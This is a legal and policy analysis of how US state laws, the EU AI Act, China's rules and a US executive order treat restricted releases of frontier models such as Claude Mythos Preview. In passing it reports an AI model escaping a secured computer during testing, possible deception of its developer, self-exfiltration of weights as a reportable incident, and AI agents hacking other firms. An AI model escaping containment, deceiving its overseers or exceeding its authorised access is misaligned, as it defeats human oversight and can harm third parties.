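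Anthropic's published examples mostly seem to fall outside this definition. An early version of Mythos Preview escaped from a secured computer during a test, but nobody died or was injured. Any incidents during internal use that involved deceiving the company might have been reportable, depending on how much danger they created, but California keeps such reports confidential.

The narrow definition matters especially for restricted releases, which depend on keeping other people out. Unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview, for example. Using somebody else's account is different from obtaining the model's weights, and even the theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A developer could therefore lose control over who uses a restricted model and have nothing to report to any of the three states unless serious harm followed.

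Illinois's audits could expose mistakes of this kind, along with doubtful uses of the exception for testers. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted documents, so it could ask why the developer published no report when it gave a model to five firms. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

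### Redactions, penalties and enforcement

A developer can redact parts of the documents that these laws make it publish in order to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full text for five years. In a report on a model like Mythos Preview, a developer could reasonably withhold details of flaws that nobody has fixed yet, so the risk of helping attackers is a weaker excuse for not publishing the rest.

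California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, after legislators cut it from $10 million. New York and Illinois also set a maximum of $1 million for a first violation, but allow up to $3 million for later ones. Operating without a disclosure statement costs $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees. These are small sums for the companies concerned. Anthropic promised its Glasswing partners up to $100 million in usage credits, a hundred times California's maximum penalty for a missing report.

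Smaller developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the civil penalties for failing to do so apply only to large frontier developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that supplied a frontier model to five firms without publishing a transparency report would break the law in all three states, yet none of the three acts sets a fine for it.

Only a state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties. In California, members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but the act gives them no similar way to complain that a developer has not published a report. Employees responsible for assessing serious risks, however, can report any violation to the Attorney General, and the act protects them from retaliation.

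California's first official summaries are due on 1 January 2027. One will cover critical safety incidents and the other employees' reports, both with names removed. New York's first annual report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. None of these has to include a count of missing transparency reports, so a developer that wrongly relied on the exception for testers might not appear in any of them.

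New York has the most room to tighten its rules, unless Congress overrides the state laws, as the White House has urged. The amended RAISE Act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The office might, for example, require a new report when a developer opens a restricted model to the public. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power, according to Cooley, so the same change there would probably need a new law.

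## The EU AI Act: when a model is placed on the market

Under the EU AI Act, a developer's duties depend on whether it places a model on the EU market. As with deployment in California, supplying one customer can be enough, but the model must be supplied for the EU market. A developer could therefore have the full set of duties after supplying a model to one bank in Frankfurt, but none after supplying it to fifty companies that use it only in the United States.

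The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, so they already applied when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software used in hiring. The amendments did not change the definition of "placing on the market" or the main duties for general-purpose models, which stayed on their original schedule, as Cooley confirms.

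### One customer in the EU is enough

Article 3(9) of the EU AI Act defines placing on the market as "the first making available" of a model on the EU market. Under Article 3(10), making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market as part of a "commercial activity", even if nobody pays.

Neither definition mentions the public or sets a minimum number of customers. Payment doesn't matter either, so the usage credits that Anthropic promised its partners would not have stopped Mythos Preview from counting as placed on the market. The law firm Weil likewise explains in *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* (2025) that the test is about making a model available to others in the EU, not necessarily selling it.

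Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of tasks and can form part of many other systems. The definition applies regardless of how the model is placed on the market, but it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The EU AI Act's *Recital 97* (2024) describes a narrower exception that covers only models used for the "sole purpose" of such work. Recitals are explanatory passages that precede the articles, and they help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them.

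Recital 97 also lists ways a model can reach the market, including software libraries, APIs, downloads and physical copies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) expand the list to nine examples, including making a model available for the first time through a cloud service and copying it onto a customer's own computers. The Commission therefore counts even a private copy for one customer, which is about as restricted as a release can be, as placing the model on the market.

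The guidelines do not bind the courts. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, and its AI Office is the only body that enforces these duties.

The phrase "commercial activity" is open to some interpretation. A company that lends its model to a public institute purely for safety tests might not be acting commercially. That would be harder to argue about a free trial for businesses the company plans to charge later, because free trials are an ordinary way of selling software.

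A developer places a model on the market only once, because the definition refers to its first supply. In the US states, a similar rule could let a developer report on a model when it goes to five firms, then publish nothing new when it goes on sale to everyone. EU law leaves less of a gap because the European Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its main pretraining run through all the changes its developer later makes. It expects the developer to keep assessing the risks throughout that time, with more thorough checks before key decisions, which would surely include opening a restricted model to the public.

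The same approach applies to updates. When Anthropic gave its partners a stronger version of Mythos Preview, the question under California's law was whether it was a "substantially modified version". Under the Commission's guidelines it would be the same model, and if the Act applied, Anthropic would still have to keep its documents and risk assessment up to date.

### Keeping a release outside the EU

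*Article 2* of the EU AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

Heron's developer supplied the model to five banks in July. If those banks had been in Chicago and the developer had forbidden them to use Heron in the EU, it would not have placed the model on the EU market. It would have had no obligations under these rules, even if 100,000 staff at each bank used the model.

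A model can also reach the EU market indirectly, as part of another company's product. Suppose a US security firm builds Heron into a scanning service and sells it to a hospital in Lyon. The Commission considers that this puts Heron on the EU market, and it holds the company that made Heron responsible. That company can avoid responsibility only by excluding distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". If it does, the security firm becomes the model's provider, the Act's term for the company that owes the duties.

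Weil therefore advises US developers who want to stay outside the Act to exclude EU use in their contracts. A customer that ignored such an exclusion would have to take on the original developer's obligations, according to *Generally Speaking* (2025), a guide by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The customer would struggle to meet them. For example, a security firm that rents access to Heron could not describe the data Heron was trained on.

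A restricted release makes it much easier for a developer to keep its model out of the EU, though having a small group of recipients is no defence in itself. The developer can write a territorial limit into fifty contracts and check whether the recipients respect it. With a public product, it would have to block users in 27 countries, and some would get around the block.

### What a developer owes

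Every provider of a general-purpose model has four duties under Article 53. It must keep technical documentation that covers the model's design, training, data and energy use, and show it to the AI Office on request. It must give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the content used for training. Article 54 also requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU.

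Under Article 55, a provider of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from theft and intrusion.

*Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, finds little realistic doubt that Mythos Preview belongs in this class. The EU threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's, and the Act's recitals mention offensive cyber capabilities as a systemic risk. If Anthropic used, say, 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train the model, California did not require a transparency report on it, but EU law presumed that it posed systemic risk.

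The two totals can also differ because the Commission counts computation that California's law does not mention. If a developer uses an AI model to write private training material, the Commission counts the computation used to write it, even if the developer later discards the material.

A developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most capable. It can't do so by pointing to its safeguards, because the European Commission considers that a model still poses the risks those safeguards are meant to reduce, even if they are strong. Limiting access to vetted partners is one such safeguard, so it would not take Mythos Preview out of the class, although Anthropic could count it towards its duty to reduce risk.

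Most developers show that they comply with these duties by following the Code of Practice, which Anthropic has signed. Signatories send the AI Office a Model Report when they place a model with systemic risk on the market. According to passages quoted in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), the report must describe, among other things, how the developer has used the model, expects to use it, and plans to develop it over the next six months.

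| Duty | Can it start before release? | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the Commission (Article 52) | Yes, often before training | Commission |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risk (Article 55) | Yes, from the start of the main pretraining run | AI Office, through the Model Report |
| Copyright policy (Article 53) | Yes, from the start of the main pretraining run | No set recipient |
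| EU representative (Article 54) | Yes, the developer must appoint one before supplying the model | No set recipient |
| Technical documentation (Article 53) | The duty attaches to models on the market | AI Office, on request |
| Information for businesses that build on the model (Article 53) | The duty attaches to models on the market | Those businesses |
| Summary of training content (Article 53) | The duty attaches to models on the market | The public |

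The summary of training content is the only item in the table that the developer must publish, and it doesn't cover the model's dangers. The EU requires more work from developers than California does and gives officials more to read, but the public could learn less. If Anthropic had published only what EU law required, readers would probably not have learned that the early version escaped from a secured computer.

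Incident reporting rules are broader in the EU than in the US states. In the Commission's view, a developer must report a serious security breach involving the model even if nobody gets hurt, and must also report a model copying its own weights out of the company. If these rules applied to Mythos Preview, Anthropic would at least have had to consider whether the reported unauthorised access was serious enough to require a report.

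The possible fines are also much larger than California's, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The EU maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $10 billion in turnover could be fined $300 million. The Commission has been able to impose these fines only since 2 August 2026, almost four months after the Mythos announcement.

### Duties that start before release

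The notice under Article 52 can be due long before a model is placed on the market. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power long before they use it, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main pretraining run begins. The notice must include that estimate, to two significant figures, and the method used. The estimate may be off by up to 30 per cent.

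Heron's training used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, spread evenly over 120 days from the start of January. That is 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so it passed the EU threshold after four days. If its developer had worked out the total on 1 December, the notice would have been due by 15 December, more than six months before the first bank got access.

Signatories to the Code of Practice also assess systemic risk throughout the model's life, and go ahead with developing, supplying or using it only if they judge the risk acceptable. New York's legislators removed a comparable condition from their law. The developer decides what level of risk is acceptable, which weakens the European condition, but it still requires a decision before release and a record that officials can question. CMS writes that signatories must complete a full assessment two weeks before placing the model on the EU market.

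These early duties do not apply to every company that trains a large model. Article 3 defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, and according to the Commission's FAQ, the notice concerns models "to be placed on the EU market". A company that trains a model exclusively for American customers can therefore argue that it never owed a notice. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, also separates whether the Act covers a model from what its developer must do before release if it does.

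A company's plans during training therefore matter, even if they later change. A developer might train a model for a worldwide launch, find in testing that it is alarmingly good at hacking, and decide to supply it only to partners in the United States. By then, it should already have notified the Commission. Anthropic sells its other models in Europe, so if it trained Mythos Preview with the same customers in mind, restricting the model later would not have excused it from notifying the Commission. An outsider would find it hard to establish what Anthropic intended during training.

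### Did anyone use Mythos Preview in the EU?

The eleven outside partners that Anthropic named in April are all American, but most are multinationals. Apple, Google and Microsoft have large offices in Ireland, and JPMorganChase owns a bank in Frankfurt.

Whether Anthropic supplied Mythos Preview for use in the EU depends on its private contracts with customers. Suppose a security engineer in a company's Dublin office used the model to search the company's code for flaws. If the contract covered the whole corporate group, Anthropic probably supplied the model for use in the EU, even though the American parent signed the contract. If it covered only staff in the United States, the engineer broke the terms, and Anthropic could fairly say that it had never supplied the model for the EU.

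Other evidence is weak. Amazon offered the model from data centres in Virginia and Melbourne and none in the EU, but the definition refers to use on the EU market, not the location of the computers, and an engineer in Dublin can send requests to Virginia. The system card names Anthropic Ireland as the provider of Anthropic's general-purpose models in the European Economic Area, so the company had an entity in place to take on the duties, but this may be standard wording that isn't specific to this model.

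The June expansion added roughly 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, which makes it less likely that the release stayed outside the EU. If one of them was in the EU and used the model there for its business, Anthropic had placed the model on the market by June at the latest, unless an exclusion applied.

### Does Article 2(8) cover a paid preview?

Anthropic's best argument for an exclusion would come from Article 2(8), which says the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it is placed on the market. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

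CMS thinks that Anthropic could probably rely on Article 2(8) if it needed to, and that Project Glasswing probably does not count as real-world testing. The firm does not explain why, but the Act's definition gives this view some support. Article 3(57) defines real-world testing as a temporary test of an AI system, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Anthropic's partners were not checking compliance with the Act. The definition also refers to AI systems, meaning finished products, and does not mention general-purpose models, so read literally, the limit on real-world testing might never apply to a model.

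The opposing reading is that the exclusion ends once a developer places a model on the market, because it covers only testing "before" that point. If Anthropic supplied Mythos Preview to a business in the EU for that business's own use, it placed the model on the market then, even though it called the model a preview. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act supports this reading, since it preserves the duty to comply when a developer places a model on the market after research and development.

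The partners were also using the model to test their own software, which is not testing "regarding" the model in any natural sense. Anthropic learned from the results, but Recital 97 refers to research and development as the sole purpose, which is stricter than California's "primary purpose". It is hard to argue that research was the only purpose of a scheme with published prices for use after the preview.

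CMS's view of real-world testing also creates a problem for the rest of its argument. If Glasswing was not real-world testing because the partners were using the model for their own purposes, it is unclear why it counts as testing the model at all. If it was testing, it took place on the code of operating systems and banks, which is far from laboratory conditions.

Pistillo would end the exclusion even earlier, when a developer starts using the model internally, though the memorandum describes the Act's application to internal use as an open question. A company that accepted Pistillo's reading could hardly claim the exclusion for a model that fifty outside organisations were using.

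The opposing reading fits the partners better. CMS's reading is more convincing for METR, Epoch AI and other bodies that received the model to evaluate it. It might also cover the weeks before the announcement, if Anthropic was mainly collecting feedback then. But Article 2(8) probably gives little protection to the scheme as a whole, and Anthropic's position depends on whether anyone used the model in the EU.

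### Effects that reach Europe

Mythos Preview affected Europe regardless of where its users were, because it found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, which also run on European computers. A German programmer who fixed open-source code after receiving a report written by the model would have been using its output in the EU.

Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to companies in other countries when "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". CMS finds it unclear whether this provision would apply if a developer blocked its model in the EU but somebody used it to hack computers there.

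The Act's text suggests a narrower answer. Article 2(1)(c) refers only to AI systems, while Article 2(1)(a) covers general-purpose models only when the developer places them on the EU market. A court would probably treat the omission of models from Article 2(1)(c) as deliberate.

Mythos Preview, together with the interface through which partners used it, could be considered an AI system as well as a model. That would bring in the rules for systems, which don't include the notice, the systemic risk assessment or the summary of training content. The main rules for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027 at the earliest.

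The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on whether a model is placed on the EU market, regardless of where it could do damage. If a company in Texas uses a frontier model to search for weaknesses in software that Spanish hospitals run, the model's developer may therefore have no duties under the Act. This gap is more serious for hacking than for most other risks, because an attacker doesn't need to be near the target.

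### What the Commission did about Mythos

In practice, EU officials spent months asking for access to Mythos. CMS, citing Politico, wrote that the EU had played little part in discussions about the model and that it was unclear whether the AI Office had access. A June commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), complained that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had spent weeks petitioning a private American company for a place in Project Glasswing.

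On 10 September 2026 the Commission announced that ENISA had access to Claude Mythos 5, a newer restricted model. By then Anthropic's selected partners had had the model for three months, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Boursorama's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos* (2026) reports that the announcement followed several months of talks between Anthropic and the EU. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the talks at five months, which means they began around the time of the original announcement. ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

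The dates do not quite match. On 17 June, nearly three months before the Commission's announcement, CEPS listed ENISA among the recipients of Mythos. ENISA may have received the older Mythos Preview first, or CEPS may have treated an offer of access as access. The US export-control order in June, which cut off Mythos 5 for a time, may also have caused a delay.

ENISA's task was to evaluate the model's cyber capabilities and defences, according to The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026). ENISA does not enforce the AI Act, so its access was closer to the early testing by Britain's AI Security Institute than to an inspection. This access also does not settle whether Anthropic had placed either model on the market, because supplying a public agency with a model for testing may not be a commercial activity, even though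 ENISA is an EU body.

The Commission had few other options in the spring. Its powers to demand information, evaluate a model, order its recall and impose fines apply only from 2 August 2026. It could already designate a model as posing systemic risk, seemingly even without evaluating it, but CMS thought this unlikely to be productive. Designation would have put Mythos Preview in a class it almost certainly belonged to already, and would not have shown that the model was on the EU market.

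Since August the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses access for an evaluation, but only if the Act covers the model. By negotiating, both sides avoided arguing about whether the Act applied. The Act's reach has since been disputed in another case, the AI Office's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported on the inquiries in October.

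CEPS draws a harsher conclusion from the episode, arguing that the legal text is mostly adequate but that the EU lacks the means to use it, above all an AI Office that can itself test models' offensive hacking skills. The point about expertise is persuasive, since officials can't judge a developer's risk assessment if they can't repeat any of the tests. CEPS's view of the legal text is less persuasive, because even a better-staffed AI Office would have no clear right to examine a model that its developer supplied only outside the EU.

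### Have EU rules kept models out of Europe?

If developers were restricting releases to avoid EU law, they might also be holding back ordinary models from Europe. The research group GovAI looked for this in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI compared availability in the EU and the UK with availability in the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay.

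Developers delayed or withheld about 41 releases in the EU (11 per cent) and about 26 in the UK (7 per cent). Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 per cent in the EU and 15 per cent in the UK. The most capable models usually arrived without delay, and the highest-ranked models were never delayed in the UK. People in the EU waited 71 days for the web app of Claude 3 Opus while it ranked highest, but European software developers could use the model through Anthropic's API from the same day as American ones.

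GovAI found 68 cases of delay or non-release across the two markets and tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or video faced more trouble than text-only models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay.

One paper found no publicly released model that a developer had delayed or withheld from the EU or the UK in the first five months of 2026. It found several models released only to selected organisations, including Claude Mythos. The paper suggests that American national security concerns may now limit European access more than regulation does, and cites the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models.

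These results are some evidence that EU law did not drive the restricted releases, but a company's public explanation for a delay may not be its real reason. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models also applied during only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not yet impose fines in any of those months. The count of zero for early 2026 covers models released to the public, so it can't show why a developer withheld a different model from the public worldwide.

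Anthropic could have avoided the EU's rules by selling Mythos Preview to the public in the United States and blocking European users. It also gave up public sales in its home market, which it had no reason to do under EU law, so avoiding the EU's rules does not fully explain the restriction.

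## China and the EU: rules that depend on public access or the number of users

In California and the EU, supplying a frontier model to a single outside customer can trigger a developer's duties. China's main rules on generative AI, by contrast, apply only to services offered to the public. In some parts of EU law, the number of users a model or service has also matters. A developer can avoid duties under the last two kinds of rules by limiting who gets a model.

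### China's test is service to the public

Seven Chinese government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023, and the Measures took effect on 15 August. Article 2 covers anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in China, including foreign companies. It excludes companies, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there.

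Hogue-Spears explains in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* that the Measures regulate the service, not the model, so neither training computation nor skill at hacking affects whether they apply. A company that offers the public a small chatbot for writing poems has to comply, while one that gives fifty firms a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, for work on their own software, probably does not.

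### What a public service has to do

The heaviest duties fall on services offered to the public that have "public opinion attributes" or "social mobilisation capability", meaning roughly that they could influence what many people think or get them to act together. The Measures don't define either phrase. In *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, 解 and 赵 (2023), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, interpret them using a 2018 regulation that lists services including forums, chat groups, short videos and live streaming. They advise companies to read the phrases broadly, since almost any service open to unspecified users might qualify.

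The provider of such a service must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, sets out the steps for a large model. The company first assesses its own service, then sends the provincial internet regulator a report on the results, its privacy policy, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It must also supply test accounts, some with its extra content filters and some without.

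Provincial officials check the documents and test the model. If it passes, the national regulator reviews and tests it again before issuing a filing number. If it fails the provincial stage, the company has to revise its documents or adjust the model and resubmit. This process gives Chinese officials a chance to use the model themselves, which California's law does not give its officials.

The review can delay a launch. By law, officials have 30 working days to process an algorithm filing, but Xie (解) and Zhao (赵) found in 2023 that companies usually needed two to three months because officials asked for more material.

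However, the assessment is mainly about content. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, sets requirements for training data, models and safety measures, and has an appendix on the main risks in training data and generated content. Hogue-Spears thinks China could extend the assessment to a model's capabilities, including advanced hacking, but would need new standards. A developer that withholds its model from the public therefore avoids a demanding inspection, though the inspectors might not have discovered the skills that worried Anthropic about Mythos Preview.

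### Business customers and limited trials

The Measures don't define "the public" either, so selling only to businesses may not exempt a developer. 解 and 赵 would look at what the business does with the model. If one of Heron's five banks were in Shanghai and used the model only to check its own code, Heron's developer would have a good case that it was not serving the public. If the bank used Heron to answer customers' questions, the service would probably count as public even though the developer had sold the model only to banks.

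Both companies might then have duties, because the bank would be offering the service to its customers and, under the CAC's official explanation of the Measures, a company that supplies generative AI through a programming interface is also a provider.

The bank could use a simpler procedure if Heron had already completed a filing. An application that calls a filed model directly needs only a registration with the local regulator, and registration does not require a security assessment report.

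Calling a release a test doesn't necessarily take it outside the Measures. 解 and 赵 warn that an invitation-only trial may count as service to the public once it has enough users, but the Measures set no threshold. A trial limited to fifty companies examining their own software would probably be small enough not to count. A programme with hundreds of thousands of users would be much harder to defend as private, even if the developer vetted every one.

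AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration*, a vendor's guide, still advises assessing closed business services and limited customer deployments case by case. Whether the exclusion applies can depend on how the local regulator interprets the rules, so a developer can't be sure of it in advance.

China's rules deal better than those of the US states with a restricted model that later spreads. The 2018 regulation calls for a new security assessment when a service gains so many users that its influence on public opinion changes significantly, whereas a public launch in the US states may need no new report.

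The public test may also affect how companies sell. JD Supra's *AI Trends For 2026* reports that foreign providers in China prefer business sales or partnerships to broad public offerings. They have other reasons for this preference, including strict data rules and a requirement that a company based in China submit the algorithm filing.

### What changed in China by late 2026

The number of filings has grown quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counted 748 filed services and 435 registered applications at the end of 2025. By 31 October 2026 the totals were 1,245 and 955, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The notice, published on 20 November, still bases the system on the 2023 Interim Measures. In it, the agency also tells providers of applications already in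 use to display the name and filing number of the model they use.

Newer Chinese rules have added duties but still depend on whether a service is offered to the public. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the 2026 measures on AI services that imitate human interaction apply to services for the public in China, and would probably not cover internal use or research. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* describes draft rules on digital avatars, released in April 2026, that also concern services offered to the public. A general clause added to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the government to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks, and may lead to further regulation.

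Hogue-Spears expects China to handle its first model of Mythos's class by staging access through vetted institutions, and argues that the filing system already suits this approach. That seems too optimistic about the present rules, because a developer that at first gave access only to agencies and selected companies would not be serving the public and would not have to file. To use the filing system this way, China would have to change both who the Measures cover and what the assessment tests.

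A Chinese company outside the Interim Measures may still be under close official attention, and the state has other ways to influence it. Hogue-Spears reports that in the summer of 2026 the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting overseas access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

### Annex XIII: 10,000 business users in the EU

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can classify a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, based on the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's training data, its types of input and output, its performance in capability tests, its autonomy and the tools it can use.

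Two of the criteria concern users. One is the number of registered end-users, for which the Act sets no threshold. The other is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market, which the Act presumes once the developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU.

Three releases of a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP show how the count works.

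| Release | Business users established in the EU | Does the presumption apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 52 organisations, all in the EU | 52 | No |
| Cloud service with 12,000 business customers, three-quarters of them in the EU | 9,000 | No |
| Cloud service with 12,000 business customers, all in the EU | 12,000 | Yes |

The release to 52 organisations would have to grow more than 190-fold to reach the threshold. The cloud service reaches it if at least five-sixths of its customers are established in the EU. The count could arguably include registered business customers that have access but never try the model, since the annex refers to users to whom the model "has been made available".

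"Registered business user" could mean a company or each employee with a work account. If the 52 organisations each registered 200 employees, counting employees would give 10,400 users and the presumption would apply. Counting companies is the more natural reading, because the annex lists end-users separately and an employee using a company's account looks more like an end-user than a business.

A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to meet one criterion for systemic risk, but the Commission must still make an overall assessment and decide whether to designate it. Under the Act's recitals, reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Commission can designate a model whose capabilities or impact match those of models above the computation threshold.

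The word "or" limits what a developer gains from a restricted release. A developer with 52 customers avoids the presumption about reach, but the Commission could still designate its model for being exceptionally good at hacking. If the model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, it is presumed to pose systemic risk however many users it has. Keeping the number of users low therefore mainly helps developers of models below that threshold whose abilities alone would not justify designation.

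### The Digital Services Act: 45 million monthly users

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Its strictest rules apply once the Commission designates a platform or search engine as having at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The law firm Pinsent Masons describes ChatGPT as the first generative AI service covered by these rules. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU over the six months ending in March, about three and a half times the threshold.

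The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer a question with or without searching the web. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, takes the designation to cover information retrieval but not conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, consider it unsettled whether the chat function is covered. They point out that OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", which might include the chat function. Their reading could allow more supervision, because most people use ChatGPT for more than searching.

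OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It will have to assess and reduce risks, including those to elections, children, mental health and public security, pay for independent audits, and give approved researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide annual revenue.

A release like Project Glasswing could hardly trigger these duties. Even if 52 organisations each gave access to 100,000 employees in the EU, the total would be 5.2 million users, less than an eighth of the threshold. The duties also apply only to search engines and platforms, and a tool that looks for flaws in a company's private code is neither.

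### Should the number of users matter?

The usual case for counting users is that many kinds of harm grow with exposure. Suppose an assistant gives one user in a million dangerously wrong medical advice each month. That would be about 159 people a month if it had 159.1 million users, but only about one person every eight years if it had 10,400. When ChatGPT was designated, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, similarly linked the closer scrutiny to the services' "large impact on our citizens and society" (Euronews, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026).

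The approach also spares small services the cost of audits and risk assessments, which a start-up with 3,000 users may be unable to pay. A threshold lets the start-up grow first and puts the expense on companies that can usually afford it. Reach is a particularly natural test for China's concern with public opinion, since a model that only a few engineers can use is unlikely to change what the population believes.

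Some dangers depend more on what one user can do than on the number of users. Suppose each of the 10,400 users had a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a cyberattack that did $1 billion of damage, whether deliberately, by accident or by letting somebody steal a password. There would be about one such attack a year. If vetting made each user a tenth as likely to cause an attack, there would still be about one a decade, even though the service had less than a four-thousandth of the users needed to reach the DSA threshold.

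These probabilities are invented, and good vetting might reduce the danger much further. But a user threshold depends only on the number of users, so it would treat fifty carefully chosen security teams the same as fifty careless firms, regardless of what they can do with the model.

The number of users can also be a poor measure of the number of people exposed. If one of Anthropic's partners used the model carelessly on a power company's systems and caused an outage, the people who lost electricity would not be counted as its users.

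Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to, for example, public health or security. A threshold based only on the number of users would exclude a highly dangerous model with fifty users, so counting users makes most sense as an additional test that covers widely used models that fall below the computation threshold.

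A threshold based on users can also take effect late. ChatGPT's search function had passed 45 million monthly users in the EU many months before the January 2027 deadline, and people kept using it in the meantime. When errors affect a few users at a time, regulators can still prevent much of the harm after the service has grown. But a serious attack could happen in the first week of a restricted release, when the model has few users.

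## GPT-5.6 and the US federal review: restricted release at the government's request

The US federal government has designed a review that takes place before the developer's chosen partners get access to a model, much earlier than any threshold based on users would apply. President Donald Trump set it up in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

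Developers take part voluntarily. But in the same month, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI, which had wanted a broad release, limited its new GPT-5.6 models to about 20 organisations because officials asked it to.

### What the executive order sets up

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to create a way to test models and a framework for working with developers.

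The tests measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and the agencies must keep the testing process classified. The agencies also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, consults other officials and then decides which models qualify.

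This definition doesn't depend on training computation. It covers a model that is good enough at hacking, even one trained with less than 10^26 operations, which California's law would not cover. But the order's tests would miss a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. The threshold's secrecy also makes planning harder, because developers can't tell in advance whether a model will exceed it.

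The framework lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government work together to choose which partners get early access.

So the 30 days come before a restricted release, although people often describe the review as happening before a public launch. The lobbying firm BGR Group also reads the order this way in *BGR Analysis Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order 06.02.2026* (2026).

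Suppose Heron's hacking capabilities put it above the secret threshold, and the first of its five banks is due to get access on 31 July. If the developer took part, the government could start testing Heron on 1 July and would have a say in which banks received it. Keeping Heron from the public could avoid a security assessment under China's rules, but limiting it to five banks would not take it outside the US process, because the order provides for a covered model to go to a few partners first. The engineers who had used Heron since May could continue to do so, since no provision in the order depends on internal use.

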